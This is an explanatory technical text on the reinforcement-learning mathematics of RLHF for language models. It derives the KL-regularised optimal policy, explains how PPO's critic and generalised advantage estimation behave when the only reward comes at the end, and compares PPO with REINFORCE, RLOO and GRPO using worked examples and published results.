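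The reduction also works in the other direction. The chain rule of probability breaks any set of probabilities for whole responses into probabilities for one token at a time, so both views allow the same policies and rank them in the same order. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) criticizes the bandit view for using a policy over whole sentences, which does not capture the way language models generate text. Because of the chain rule, this criticism does not apply to the objective. The paper's stronger point is that a score for the whole response contains no feedback on individual tokens, which is a loss if such feedback is available.

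The argument also needs the prompts to be independent of the responses. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, derive the bandit from two conditions: the discount factor is 1, and the policy takes no further action until the sequence ends. Those conditions are enough for a single episode, but a policy trains on many prompts. If one response could influence the next prompt, the policy might earn a higher total score by accepting a lower score now. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) lists independent prompts as part of the simplification, and Cai makes them central to it. In the OpenAI experiments, the prompts came from a fixed collection, so the responses could not influence them.

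### Which conditions really matter?

The problem would still be a bandit without the condition γ = 1, but it would have the wrong objective. If γ were 0.99, the return for a response of T tokens would be 0.99^(T−1) times its score, so a summary of 24 tokens would keep 79 per cent of its score and one of 48 tokens only 62 per cent. The return would still be a single number that depends on the finished response, but maximising it would favour short responses when scores are positive and long ones when they are negative.

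The problem is still a bandit when rewards arrive during the response, as long as they are not discounted. The KL penalty, for example, uses the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for the response and the reference model's. Both probabilities are products over tokens, so the log ratio is a sum with one term per token, and Ouyang and colleagues apply the penalty token by token. The total depends only on the finished response, so it can be included in the bandit's reward. Treating the response as one action loses no information about the timing of the reward model's scores when it gives only one, at the end. If it also gave separate scores along the way, the objective would still be correct, but the information about when each reward arrived would be lost.

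The deterministic transitions matter much more than the single final score or the lack of discounting. Go also has a single result at the end, and a program can learn to play it without discounting. But the opponent answers every move, so a player can't choose all its moves in advance and needs a policy that responds to the opponent's. A language model receives no outside input until it has finished its response, so it could in principle choose every token before writing the first one.

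In the Atari experiments, rewards arrived at every step and the algorithm discounted them. The agent also didn't know in advance how the screen would change after each move. Even if a game always reacts in the same way to the same moves, the agent has to play it to learn how. Kaufmann and colleagues say the main appeal of the bandit view is that the agent doesn't have to explore the environment's dynamics, because they are deterministic. It would be more accurate to call them deterministic *and known*, since a language model doesn't need practice to discover what happens when it adds a word to a text.

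Multi-turn conversation breaks the reduction to a bandit because the user's reply is unpredictable, which makes transitions between turns random, and because the next prompt depends on the last response. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) limits its token-level account to one turn for simplicity. A prompt can still contain the earlier part of a conversation, and about 8 per cent of the customer prompts in the reward-model data of Ouyang and colleagues were in the "chat" category. But each episode ended after the model's next message, so training did not include the user's reply to it.

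### The best policy under a KL penalty

The solution to a plain bandit is to choose the action with the highest reward every time. For a language model, this would mean giving one fixed response to each prompt. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this *distribution collapse*. They stress that it would happen even with a perfect reward and enough exploration, because variety doesn't in itself raise the average reward.

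The KL penalty changes the solution. Write ρ for the reference model. For each prompt, the policy now maximises

$$\sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x) \left[ r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} \right].$$

The best policy has an exact formula, and the proof takes three steps. First, rewrite the reward as β log e^{r/β}, which puts everything inside a single logarithm:

$$-\beta \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}}.$$

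The denominator would be a set of probabilities if it added up to 1. So the second step is to divide it by its sum, Z(x), and call the result π*:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}.$$

The objective then equals

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy.

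Take a prompt with three possible responses, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and suppose that their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the weights are 0.70 × 1, 0.25 × 2.72 and 0.05 × 7.39, or 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37. Dividing by their sum, 1.75, gives the second row of this table:

| | Response A (reward 0) | Response B (reward 1) | Response C (reward 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
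| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Best policy, β = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Best policy, β = 0.1 | less than 0.001 | less than 0.001 | more than 0.999 |

Each extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds against another response by e^{1/β}, which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and 7.4 when β is 0.5. With β = 1, a policy that always gave response C would get a reward of 2 minus a penalty of log(1/0.05), or about 3, for a total of about −1. The unchanged reference model would score 0.35, and the best policy would score log 1.75, or about 0.56.

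Two responses with equal rewards keep the same relative odds as under the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues relied on this when they asked people to judge only the style of a continuation and used the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, where the reference model is the prior, e^{r/β} acts as the evidence, and π* is the posterior. They conclude that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for this kind of training, since it fails without the KL term, while other methods that minimise a divergence work well without reinforcement learning. They concede that in translation or summarisation there is a case for wanting only the single best output, and that their view doesn't yet explain why the average reward in RLHF experiments grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence. Cai adds that recent training on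 reasoning tasks suggests the KL term may not be necessary, partly because rule-based rewards are harder to exploit than a learned reward model.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for the trajectories of AI agents. For plain text, the chain rule guarantees that some token-by-token policy produces π* exactly. If chance events occur during the episode, there may be no such policy, because the formula for π* would make lucky outcomes more frequent, and the agent controls only its own actions.

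### A free constant for every prompt

The formula also settles what happens to the reward's undetermined zero point. In the Atari experiments, people compared clips from different situations, and their answers left one constant per step undetermined. Language-model comparisons leave much more open, because both responses always answer the same prompt. Add any amount f(x) to the score of every response to prompt x, and the difference between two scores stays the same:

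$$[r(x, y_1) + f(x)] - [r(x, y_2) + f(x)] = r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2).$$

So the comparisons contain no evidence about whether a good summary of one post deserves a higher score than a good summary of another. Adding the same constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change how well the scores fit the comparisons.

In a bandit, adding a constant f(x) to every response's reward doesn't change the best policy. It multiplies every weight ρe^{r/β} by e^{f(x)/β}, and dividing by Z(x) cancels that factor. Adding 5 to all three rewards in the example leaves every entry in the table unchanged. The constant also gives the policy no reason to make its responses longer or shorter, because a response gets it once however many tokens it has, whereas an Atari agent would get it at every step.

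The constants can still make training noisier. If the scores for one prompt are all around 10 and those for another are all around 0, a mediocre response to the first prompt looks better than an excellent response to the second. A baseline that depends on the prompt corrects for this. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all scores by the same amount so that responses written by their labellers had an average score of zero, which corrects the overall level but not the differences between prompts.

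Doubling every reward changes the best policy in the same way as halving β. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model's outputs to a variance of 1, so a given β had roughly the same effect from one reward model to the next.

### Why the bandit is still hard

π* is hard to find even with its formula, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible continuation. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257²⁴, or about 10¹¹³, possible continuations of 24 tokens, which is far too many to sum over. Ziegler and colleagues trained on 2 million continuations in total, a tiny fraction of that number.

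Pretraining makes the search feasible. If a policy started from random weights, as the Atari agents did, its continuations would be random strings of tokens. People could hardly choose between them, and their scores would teach the policy very little. A pretrained model already writes mostly sensible text, and some of its continuations are happier in tone than others. Kreutzer and colleagues similarly noted that earlier bandit methods could learn simple classification tasks from scratch, but neural translation needed a "warm start" from a system that could already translate.

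The distance from the reference model roughly indicates how much searching remains. For the happy continuations, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a KL divergence of 10, measured with natural logarithms. Sampling from the reference model and keeping only the top 1 in 22,000 continuations would give the same distance, since log 22,000 is about 10. For the descriptive continuations they aimed for 6, which corresponds to keeping 1 in 400. These filters are demanding, but far less demanding than finding one text in 10¹¹³. The policy is also a single network, so what it learns from one continuation carries over to similar ones.

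To see how close training came to the best policy, π*, Ziegler and colleagues replaced human judgments with a program that scored how positive a text was. They estimated the reward of π* by drawing many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by e^{r/β}. After training on 2 million continuations, a smaller model with 124 million parameters was still well short of the best possible reward for its KL divergence, and longer training closed most of the gap. The shortfall reflects the difficulty of optimisation rather than errors in a reward model, since the program's scores were exact. The researchers couldn't make this comparison at larger KL divergences, because sampling from the reference model would almost never produce the high-reward responses the estimate depends on.

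### Does a response have a horizon?

The bandit formulation treats the whole response as one decision, so the horizon is one. If each token is a separate decision, a 48-token summary has a horizon of 48, because the first token can affect the score given after the last one.

The idea of a horizon arguably no longer applies, because there is nothing left to choose. In Atari, the researchers could vary the horizon. They set it to about 100 steps, and since rewards kept arriving, 50 or 200 might also have worked. With one reward at the end, the only sensible horizon is the full length of the response. If the horizon were ten tokens, the algorithm would never connect the tokens before the last ten with the score. If it covered only the current token, the algorithm would train the last token of each response and leave all the others as they were in the reference model.

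A single score forces us to treat the response as one action, but the response still has a horizon because it consists of many tokens. The log of π(y | x) is a sum over those tokens, so strengthening the response strengthens every token in it. In code, as Lambert explains, the bandit view means computing one advantage for the sequence and copying it to all of its tokens. Rewarding a good summary that contains one wrong date therefore makes the wrong date more likely too. Only other summaries, some with the right date and some with the wrong one, can correct this, just as many games were needed to identify the decisive move in the coin-tossing example. The bandit view thus gives the right objective but doesn't identify which tokens deserve the credit. People could shorten the horizon to a single token by marking the wrong date itself, but that would be a different kind of feedback.

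### Scoring a conversation one turn at a time

For conversational models trained in this way, such as ChatGPT, Knox and colleagues' 2023 paper on mistaking advantage for reward treats a whole message as the action and the user as the environment. Choosing tokens one by one is then only a practical way of selecting a very large action, because the user doesn't respond until the message is complete. Training each message as a separate bandit amounts to setting γ = 0 for the conversation, so the policy ignores everything after its next message. Knox and colleagues call this an unexplained decision, since rewards in a sequential task are supposed to add up. The comparisons can't justify it either, because each covers one message and so they produce the same reward model whatever γ is, even though γ can change which policy is best.

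Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a table but doesn't say which day. The assistant can guess the day, which earns 1 point and ends the conversation, or ask for it, which earns nothing now but leads to a correct booking worth 3 points on the next turn. If the reward model has learned the immediate rewards, a policy trained with γ = 0 will guess.

If labellers judge by regret, the same training leads to the right choice. The best achievable total is 3, so asking has an optimal advantage of 3 − 3 = 0 and guessing has one of 1 − 3 = −2. Labellers therefore prefer the question, and the reward model gives it the higher score, so the policy asks even with γ = 0. Knox and colleagues propose keeping the algorithm but interpreting the reward model as a model of the optimal advantage, in which case the value of γ would no longer matter.

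This would explain why training one turn at a time works as well as it does. But labellers would have to judge where a conversation is heading without seeing the rest of it, which is harder than in the delivery game, where they could see the destination. The optimal advantage is also defined as if every later message will be the best possible. Asking for the day only helps if the assistant can then use the answer, so a labeller who overestimates the assistant's skill will favour questions whose answers it can't use.

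The new interpretation also makes it risky to reuse these scores to train on whole conversations. Suppose the reward model scores every reply about cooking 5 points higher than every reply about tax. In a bandit, this difference is another free constant. But if an algorithm adds up the scores over several turns, the policy can gain 5 points per turn by steering a user with a tax question towards recipes. Comparisons between replies to the same prompt could not have corrected this error.

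## What does PPO do when the only reward comes at the end?

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) treats each token of a response as an action and estimates its advantage, even though only the whole response gets a score. These estimates rely on the critic's predictions of that score. How much PPO gains over a plain bandit method depends largely on how accurate those predictions are.

### Built for robots and Atari

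*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO as a way to learn more from each batch of experience. The basic policy gradient makes one small change to the weights per batch and then needs fresh data. Taking several steps on the same batch saves data but often changes the policy so much that performance collapses. TRPO, which Christiano and colleagues used for their robots, prevents this but is complicated to implement. PPO uses a simple clipping rule instead.

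The researchers tested the rule on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it. The negative average comes from one robot that did far worse than random. On 49 Atari games, PPO earned the most reward over the course of training in 30. A2C, the algorithm used in the 2017 Atari experiments with human feedback, did so in one.

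In long-horizon control tasks, PPO often updates the policy long before the episode ends, so the critic has to estimate the rewards that would have come after the cut-off. A language model finishes its response before the update, so the critic isn't needed for that purpose, but it can still reduce noise and help work out which tokens mattered.

Ziegler and colleagues brought PPO to language models with few changes. They used the existing PPO2 implementation, set γ to 1, made four passes over each batch and left most other settings at their defaults. Stiennon and colleagues also made four passes, and they set λ, which controls how much PPO relies on its critic, to 0.95. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) traces that value to the traditional robot and Atari tasks, where rewards add up over an episode and make the return very noisy.

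### One update, step by step

In the summarization experiments, an update starts with a batch of Reddit posts (512 for the smaller model). The policy generates a summary of each post, and the software records the probability the policy gave to every token. The reward model then scores each finished summary.

Next, the reference model reads the same summaries and computes the probability it would have given to each token. This allows PPO to divide the KL penalty among the tokens. With π for the policy and ρ for the reference model, the reward for token t is

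$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{\rho(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})},$$

and the last token also receives the reward model's score. These rewards add up to the same total as in the bandit view. Suppose β is 0.05, as in the main runs by Stiennon and colleagues, and the policy gives a token a probability of 0.4 where the reference model gives 0.2. The token's reward is −0.05 × log 2, or about −0.035. If the two probabilities were the other way round, the token would earn a bonus of 0.035. The penalty is still positive on average, because the policy more often picks the tokens it has made more likely.

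With a KL penalty, the final score isn't the only reward. The penalty indicates which tokens departed from the reference model, but not which ones made the summary good.

The critic then predicts the reward still to come before each token, and PPO combines its predictions with the actual rewards to estimate an advantage A for each token. Finally, it adjusts the policy to increase the average of

$$\min\left( w_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(w_t,\, 1 - \epsilon,\, 1 + \epsilon)\, A_t \right).$$

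Here w is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the policy wrote the summary, and ε is usually 0.2. If a token had a probability of 0.10 and has a positive advantage, raising its probability increases the objective only up to 0.12. With a negative advantage, lowering the probability increases the objective only until it reaches 0.08. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum in the formula leaves the full correction in place.

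At the first step on a new batch, every w is exactly 1, so clipping has no effect. Ziegler and colleagues took one step per pass, so clipping could affect only the second, third and fourth steps in their setup. The critic also trains on the batch by reducing the squared error of its predictions. PPO then discards the batch and samples new responses.

The KL penalty is still useful alongside clipping, which only limits how far the policy moves from the version that generated the current batch. Training on a million summaries in batches of 512 takes nearly 2,000 updates, and small changes can add up to a large move away from the starting model. The penalty discourages that move.

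The procedure needs four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. Stiennon and colleagues made the policy, reward model and critic the same size. The policy and critic take up the most memory, because training stores extra numbers for every weight. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, put the memory needed for a critic with 7 billion parameters at 112 gigabytes. When a program checks the answers and there is no KL penalty, as in much training on mathematics, the reward and reference models are not needed, and the critic is the main use of memory beyond the policy. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists the critic's memory use among the reasons why methods without a critic have become the default for language models.

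### From one score to four advantages

PPO estimates advantages with *generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in their 2015 paper. It starts from the change in the critic's prediction at each step, plus any reward received there:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The advantage is this change plus a shrinking share of all the later ones:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\, \delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2 \delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

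Suppose a response has four tokens and earns a score of 1, with γ = 1 and no KL penalty. The critic's predictions before the four tokens are 0.4, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7. The first token raises the prediction from 0.4 to 0.5, so its δ is 0.1. The second lowers it to 0.2, so its δ is −0.3. The third raises it to 0.7, so its δ is 0.5. The last token's δ is the score minus the final prediction, 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. With λ = 0.95, the first token's advantage is 0.1 − 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.95² × 0.5 + 0.95³ × 0.3, or about 0.52.

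| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's prediction before the token | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Advantage, λ = 0 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Advantage, λ = 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Advantage, λ = 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Bandit method with a baseline of 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The difference is clearest at the second token, where the critic's prediction fell before rising again at the third. With λ = 0, PPO discourages the second token even though the response succeeded. With λ = 1, the advantage adds up the changes in prediction from that token onward, which equals the final score minus the prediction before the token. As long as scores are 0 or 1 and predictions lie in between, λ = 1 never discourages a token in a successful response or encourages one in a failed response. The critic then serves only as a baseline that varies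 from token to token.

With an accurate critic, λ = 0 and λ = 1 give the same advantage on average. After the second token, the response has a 20 per cent chance of success. With λ = 1, the token's advantage is 0.5 if the response succeeds and −0.5 if it fails, which averages 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.3. With λ = 0, the advantage is −0.3 from a single response, while λ = 1 only approaches that value when averaged over many responses.

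This works even better in text than in Atari. The current text and the chosen token determine the next state, so the difference between the true values before and after the token is exactly its advantage. In a game with random events, the difference equals an action's advantage only on average.

When the critic is wrong, a larger λ is preferable. Schulman and colleagues showed that λ = 1 gives an unbiased estimate however bad the critic is, while a smaller λ lets the critic's errors bias the policy's update. They regard this bias as more harmful than noise because even unlimited data won't remove it.

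### The same λ in a longer response

With λ = 0.95, the final score enters the first token's advantage with a weight of 0.95^(T−1) in a response of T tokens. This weight is 0.86 for the four-token example, about 0.31 for 24 tokens, 0.09 for 48, and practically zero for 1,000. The same λ that gives nearly the same result as λ = 1 in the short example therefore makes the advantages at the start of a long response depend almost entirely on the critic.

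An accurate critic makes up for this. Suppose a 1,000-token solution to a maths problem begins with a choice of method that raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.9. The critic's prediction should then jump by 0.5, and this jump counts in full however much text follows. The critic has already learned from earlier responses how such openings tend to end, so the final score doesn't have to reach the first token directly.

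Now suppose the critic keeps predicting 0.4 until the end. If the solution is correct, the only change is a rise of 0.6 at the last token, and its influence fades over roughly the 20 tokens before it. The choice of method gets almost no credit, and each further success will give it just as little until the critic improves.

### Do critics notice which tokens matter?

Ziegler and colleagues used one network for both the policy and the critic. Stiennon and colleagues separated them because early training of the critic could otherwise damage the pretrained policy. When they compared the two designs, the separate critic clearly led to higher reward. This reward was the reward model's score, not human preference, and the comparison doesn't show how accurate either critic was. Separation also let them start the critic from the reward model's weights, which seemed a natural choice since both networks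 take text as input and output a number.

Kazemnejad and colleagues measured the critic's accuracy while training a model with 7 billion parameters on competition maths problems. After each reasoning step in a solution, they had the model complete the rest 256 times. The share of correct answers gives a close estimate of the true value at that point. At its best, the critic came within 0.05 of this estimate only 65 per cent of the time. When it had to pick the highest-value step from five sampled options, it did little better than chance for most of training. Its errors also grew towards the end of solutions, perhaps because openings resemble one another and later steps vary more.

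This critic scored well on the usual measure, with an *explained variance* (the share of the variation in outcomes that its predictions account for) between 0.7 and 0.9. A critic can score well on this measure by distinguishing hard problems from easy ones, even if it cannot identify which step of a solution went wrong.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found this pattern. Their critics distinguished successful responses from failures, but predictions within a response stayed nearly flat where the true value changed sharply. As training went on, the critics got better at telling successes from failures, but their predictions varied less within each response. *TPPO* (2026) also reports that critics got worse during training at predicting whether a step raised or lowered the chance of success.

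Part of the explanation lies in how critics learn. With λ = 1 in the critic's training, every token in a response has the same target, the final score R. The average squared error then splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t} (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar{v} - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t} (v_t - \bar{v})^2,$$

where v is the prediction at each token and v̄ is their average. The second part penalizes any variation. For a response that scores 1, predictions of 0.2 and 0.8 have an average error of 0.34, while predicting 0.5 twice gives 0.25. This can't be the full explanation, though. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the true values would still minimize the error over all responses, because different outcomes follow the same partial text. Li and colleagues also point out that neighbouring states differ by one token, so training on all of them repeats almost the same adjustment many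 times.

Their remedy is to train the critic at only three points, 30, 60 and 90 per cent of the way through a response, with a fourth point in very long ones. This raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average on seven maths benchmarks from 37.6 to 45.6 per cent. The gain was smaller for an 8-billion-parameter model, from 48.5 to 50.5. Three randomly chosen points gave 36.6 on the smaller model, no better than ordinary PPO, so training on fewer points isn't enough. Random points also reduce the penalty on variation just as much, so that penalty can't be the main problem.

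Generative critics, which use a language model's ability to write text, may also help. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) found that they improved more with model size than ordinary critics did.

### Replacing the critic with more samples

VinePPO, proposed by Kazemnejad and colleagues, estimates values without a critic. At each reasoning step, the policy writes nine continuations, and their average score is the value. The change in value over a step is the advantage for all its tokens. The method has to return to earlier states, which a program can do with text by feeding in the same words again. A "vine" version of TRPO used the same idea in 2015, but few simulators can return to an earlier state.

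VinePPO beat PPO on both maths datasets and with both models tested. With the 7-billion-parameter model, each round of training took up to twice as long, but VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer rounds and about two-thirds of the time. The researchers attribute the improvement to more accurate values. However, their search over PPO's settings had selected λ = 1, so PPO compared the final score with a prediction, whereas VinePPO compared the values before and after each step of the response. Some of the gain may therefore come from removing noise from later in the response.

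The experiments also showed that most reasoning steps hardly changed the chance of a correct answer, which suggests why assigning credit precisely could be worth the extra computation. Solutions in these tests had at most 1,024 tokens. Sampling nine continuations from every step takes much more computation for longer solutions.

### Why PPO collapsed on long reasoning

Yuan and colleagues tried ordinary PPO on a 32-billion-parameter model that wrote long chains of reasoning before answering. The model's responses soon became much shorter, and its accuracy on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) fell. The researchers blame the critic, for two reasons.

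One is starting the critic from a reward model. A reward model learns to score finished responses and gives low scores to unfinished ones, so as a critic it predicts a higher score with almost every added token. This gave the earliest tokens the most inflated advantages, which the researchers think pushed the policy towards short responses. (Stiennon and colleagues had started their critic the same way without such a collapse, but their summaries had fewer than 48 tokens.) The collapse disappeared when the researchers held the policy fixed at first and trained only the critic, using the final scores of the policy's responses.

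Setting λ = 0.95 also causes a problem for the critic. PPO usually builds the critic's targets from the same advantages it uses for the policy, so the final score hardly affects the targets for early tokens. The critic then learns mostly from its own earlier predictions. Yuan and colleagues set λ to 1 for the critic and kept a lower value for the policy. They call the combined method *value-calibrated PPO*, or VC-PPO.

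| Training on AIME problems, responses within an 8,000-token context | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO, λ = 0.95 | 5.6 |
| VC-PPO, λ = 0.9 for the policy | 34.3 |
| VC-PPO, λ = 0.95 for the policy | 41.3 |
| VC-PPO, λ = 0.99 for the policy | 41.9 |
| VC-PPO, λ = 1 for the policy | 29.4 |

The researchers also report a run without separate λ values, which scored 29.4. Since that score matches the bottom row, it was probably the run with λ = 1 for both networks. If so, the experiments don't show how a pretrained critic would do with the usual 0.95 for both, or how much of the improvement comes from each remedy.

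Even so, the lower rows are good evidence that a critic can help. With λ = 0.99, the final score has almost no direct weight a thousand tokens earlier, so the training signal for much of a long response came almost entirely from the critic's predictions. The policy still did much better than with λ = 1. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that λ = 1 worked best, but their solutions were shorter and they didn't train the critic first.

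Yuan and colleagues also claim, incorrectly for λ below 1, that an arbitrary critic adds no bias to the policy's updates. Their derivation correctly drops the prediction that serves as a baseline, but the later predictions, which stand in for the unseen part of the return, remain in the formula. A bad critic gets these later predictions wrong, which can bias the updates. This is why the 2015 paper on GAE limits its guarantee to λ = 1.

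### How much do the details matter?

Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, tested PPO's details on a deliberately easy task. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems it could already solve, so a sound method should reach nearly 100 per cent success. With λ = 1, ordinary PPO improved for a while and then collapsed.

Changing the clipping rule alone stabilized training. PPO limits the *ratio* between new and old probabilities, so a token at 0.001 can only rise to 0.0012 before the objective stops favoring further increases, while one at 0.5 can rise to 0.6. The alternative rule limits the absolute change in probability equally for both. But lowering λ from 1 to 0.99 then made training unstable again. The critic was predicting scores outside the possible range of 0 to 1, and restricting its output to that range restored stability.

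Two common practices also turned out to be misleading or harmful. With λ = 0.99 in the critic's targets, explained variance rose almost to 1 while training was still unstable, because the critic was largely predicting its own earlier output. Rescaling each batch of advantages to the same spread, a standard step in many implementations, caused trouble once the policy had nearly mastered the task, because the true advantages were close to zero and the rescaling mostly amplified noise. Kazemnejad and colleagues had listed the same step among the details that worked best for them.

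To deal with varying response lengths, Qi and colleagues adopted a λ that depends on the length L:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}.$$

With α = 0.4, the final score's weight on the first token is about 0.08, whether the response has 24 tokens or 1,000. On about 40,000 maths problems, the full recipe beat both an earlier critic-based recipe and a method that compares 16 responses to the same prompt instead of using a critic. The comparison used equal numbers of responses and didn't count the critic's extra computation.

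Other papers disagree about the source of the instability. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, consider the critic a major source. For example, if training discards responses that hit the length limit for both networks, the critic learns the expected score of only the responses that finish, and the policy is not penalized for running over. They therefore discard these responses only for the policy. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) instead attributes the instability to the updates, and reports that it recedes when they are small and low in noise. Its experiments used the predictions of a trained, frozen critic as the only reward and matched ordinary PPO on maths. The results by Qi and colleagues suggest that both explanations are partly right, since the clipping rule was enough with λ = 1, but a lower λ also required a better-behaved critic.

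The value of a critic also depends on how much data goes into each update. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) compared PPO with a critic-free method in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better when batches were small. In the maths runs, a version of PPO that relied almost entirely on its critic for early tokens fell behind the critic-free method once batches reached about 1,000 responses. Versions that gave the final score a weight of at least 0.14 on every token ended with about the same performance as the critic-free method. A larger batch averages out the noise that a critic is meant to reduce, but not the critic's own errors.

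## Can simpler algorithms replace PPO?

PPO's critic and clipping rule address problems that are serious in Atari and robot control, where a policy starts from random weights and the environment can be unpredictable. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that RLHF for language models mostly lacks these problems, so REINFORCE, an older and much simpler method, should work at least as well. Later evidence largely supports training without a critic when batches are large, but doing without newly sampled responses during training has proved harder.

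### The argument for REINFORCE

A pretrained model has few real options at each step. Llama's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, but in the supervised model that Ahmadian and colleagues started from, the most likely token had about 60 per cent of the probability at each step after the first. The top 16 had more than 90 per cent. The researchers expect gradient estimates to vary much less for such a policy than for a random one, so they see little reason to accept a critic's bias in exchange for less noise. Text is also deterministic and the reward model scores only finished responses, so REINFORCE can treat the whole response as one action:

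$$\nabla_\theta J \approx (R(x, y) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x).$$

R is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty, and b is a baseline. In the simplest version, b is the average of all rewards so far in training, so computing it requires no extra model.

The researchers trained the open model Pythia-6.9B to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. They also trained Pythia and Llama-7B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogues. When they trained Llama with PPO, they tried λ values of 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0, and the reward fell with each decrease. Clipping affected less than 5 per cent of the loss on average, and training went about as well or slightly better without it.

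These two results fit the argument but don't prove it. A lower λ makes PPO rely more on its critic, so the drop in reward may be due to a poor critic rather than to there being little noise to remove. Yuan and colleagues, for example, did better with λ = 0.99 than with λ = 1 after training the critic in advance. The researchers also took only two gradient steps per batch, so clipping could act only on the second. It would matter more in a run that reuses its data heavily.

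GPT-4 then compared each model's outputs with the reference summary or, for dialogue, with the response people had preferred. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama | Average length in tokens (dialogue, Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 | 60.6 |
| RLOO, two responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 | 58.6 |
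| RAFT, four responses per prompt | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 | 62.4 |
| REINFORCE with an average-reward baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 | 47.2 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 | 39.1 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 | 16.5 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 | 104.4 |

RLOO is a version of REINFORCE that compares several responses to the same prompt. RAFT also samples several responses but fine-tunes the model only on the best one. DPO trains directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model.

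Vanilla policy gradient is essentially PPO with λ = 1 and no clipping. It still treats each token as an action, yet its results are close to those of REINFORCE, so modelling partial responses brought no benefit here but did little harm. The gap between vanilla policy gradient (52.3) and PPO (32.0) in the Llama dialogues is much larger.

PPO's results there look suspicious. Its responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four samples. When a user asked why it hurts to stretch too hard, the PPO model replied in one sentence that overstretching can cause soreness or injury, while the RLOO model also explained why and advised stretching gradually. The researchers told GPT-4 to pick the more helpful response, so short answers were likely to lose. They didn't check its choices against human ones.

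GPT-4's preferences can't fully explain the gap, however, because PPO also scored lower on the reward model that all the reinforcement learning methods were trained to maximise. This suggests that the PPO baseline was poorly tuned. The researchers tried only two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO.

### Comparing responses to the same prompt

RLOO stands for *REINFORCE leave-one-out*. For each prompt, the policy writes several responses, and the baseline for each one is the average reward of the others. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, subtracts the average of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation. If r is a response's reward, r̄ the group's mean reward and σ its standard deviation, the GRPO advantage is

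$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose four responses have rewards of 1, 3, 2 and 6. The last three rewards average about 3.67, so the first response's RLOO advantage is 1 − 3.67 = −2.67. All four rewards have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of about 1.87, so the first response's GRPO advantage is (1 − 3)/1.87, or about −1.07.

| | Response A | Response B | Response C | Response D |
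|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| RLOO advantage | −2.67 | 0 | −1.33 | 4 |
| Reward minus group mean | −2 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
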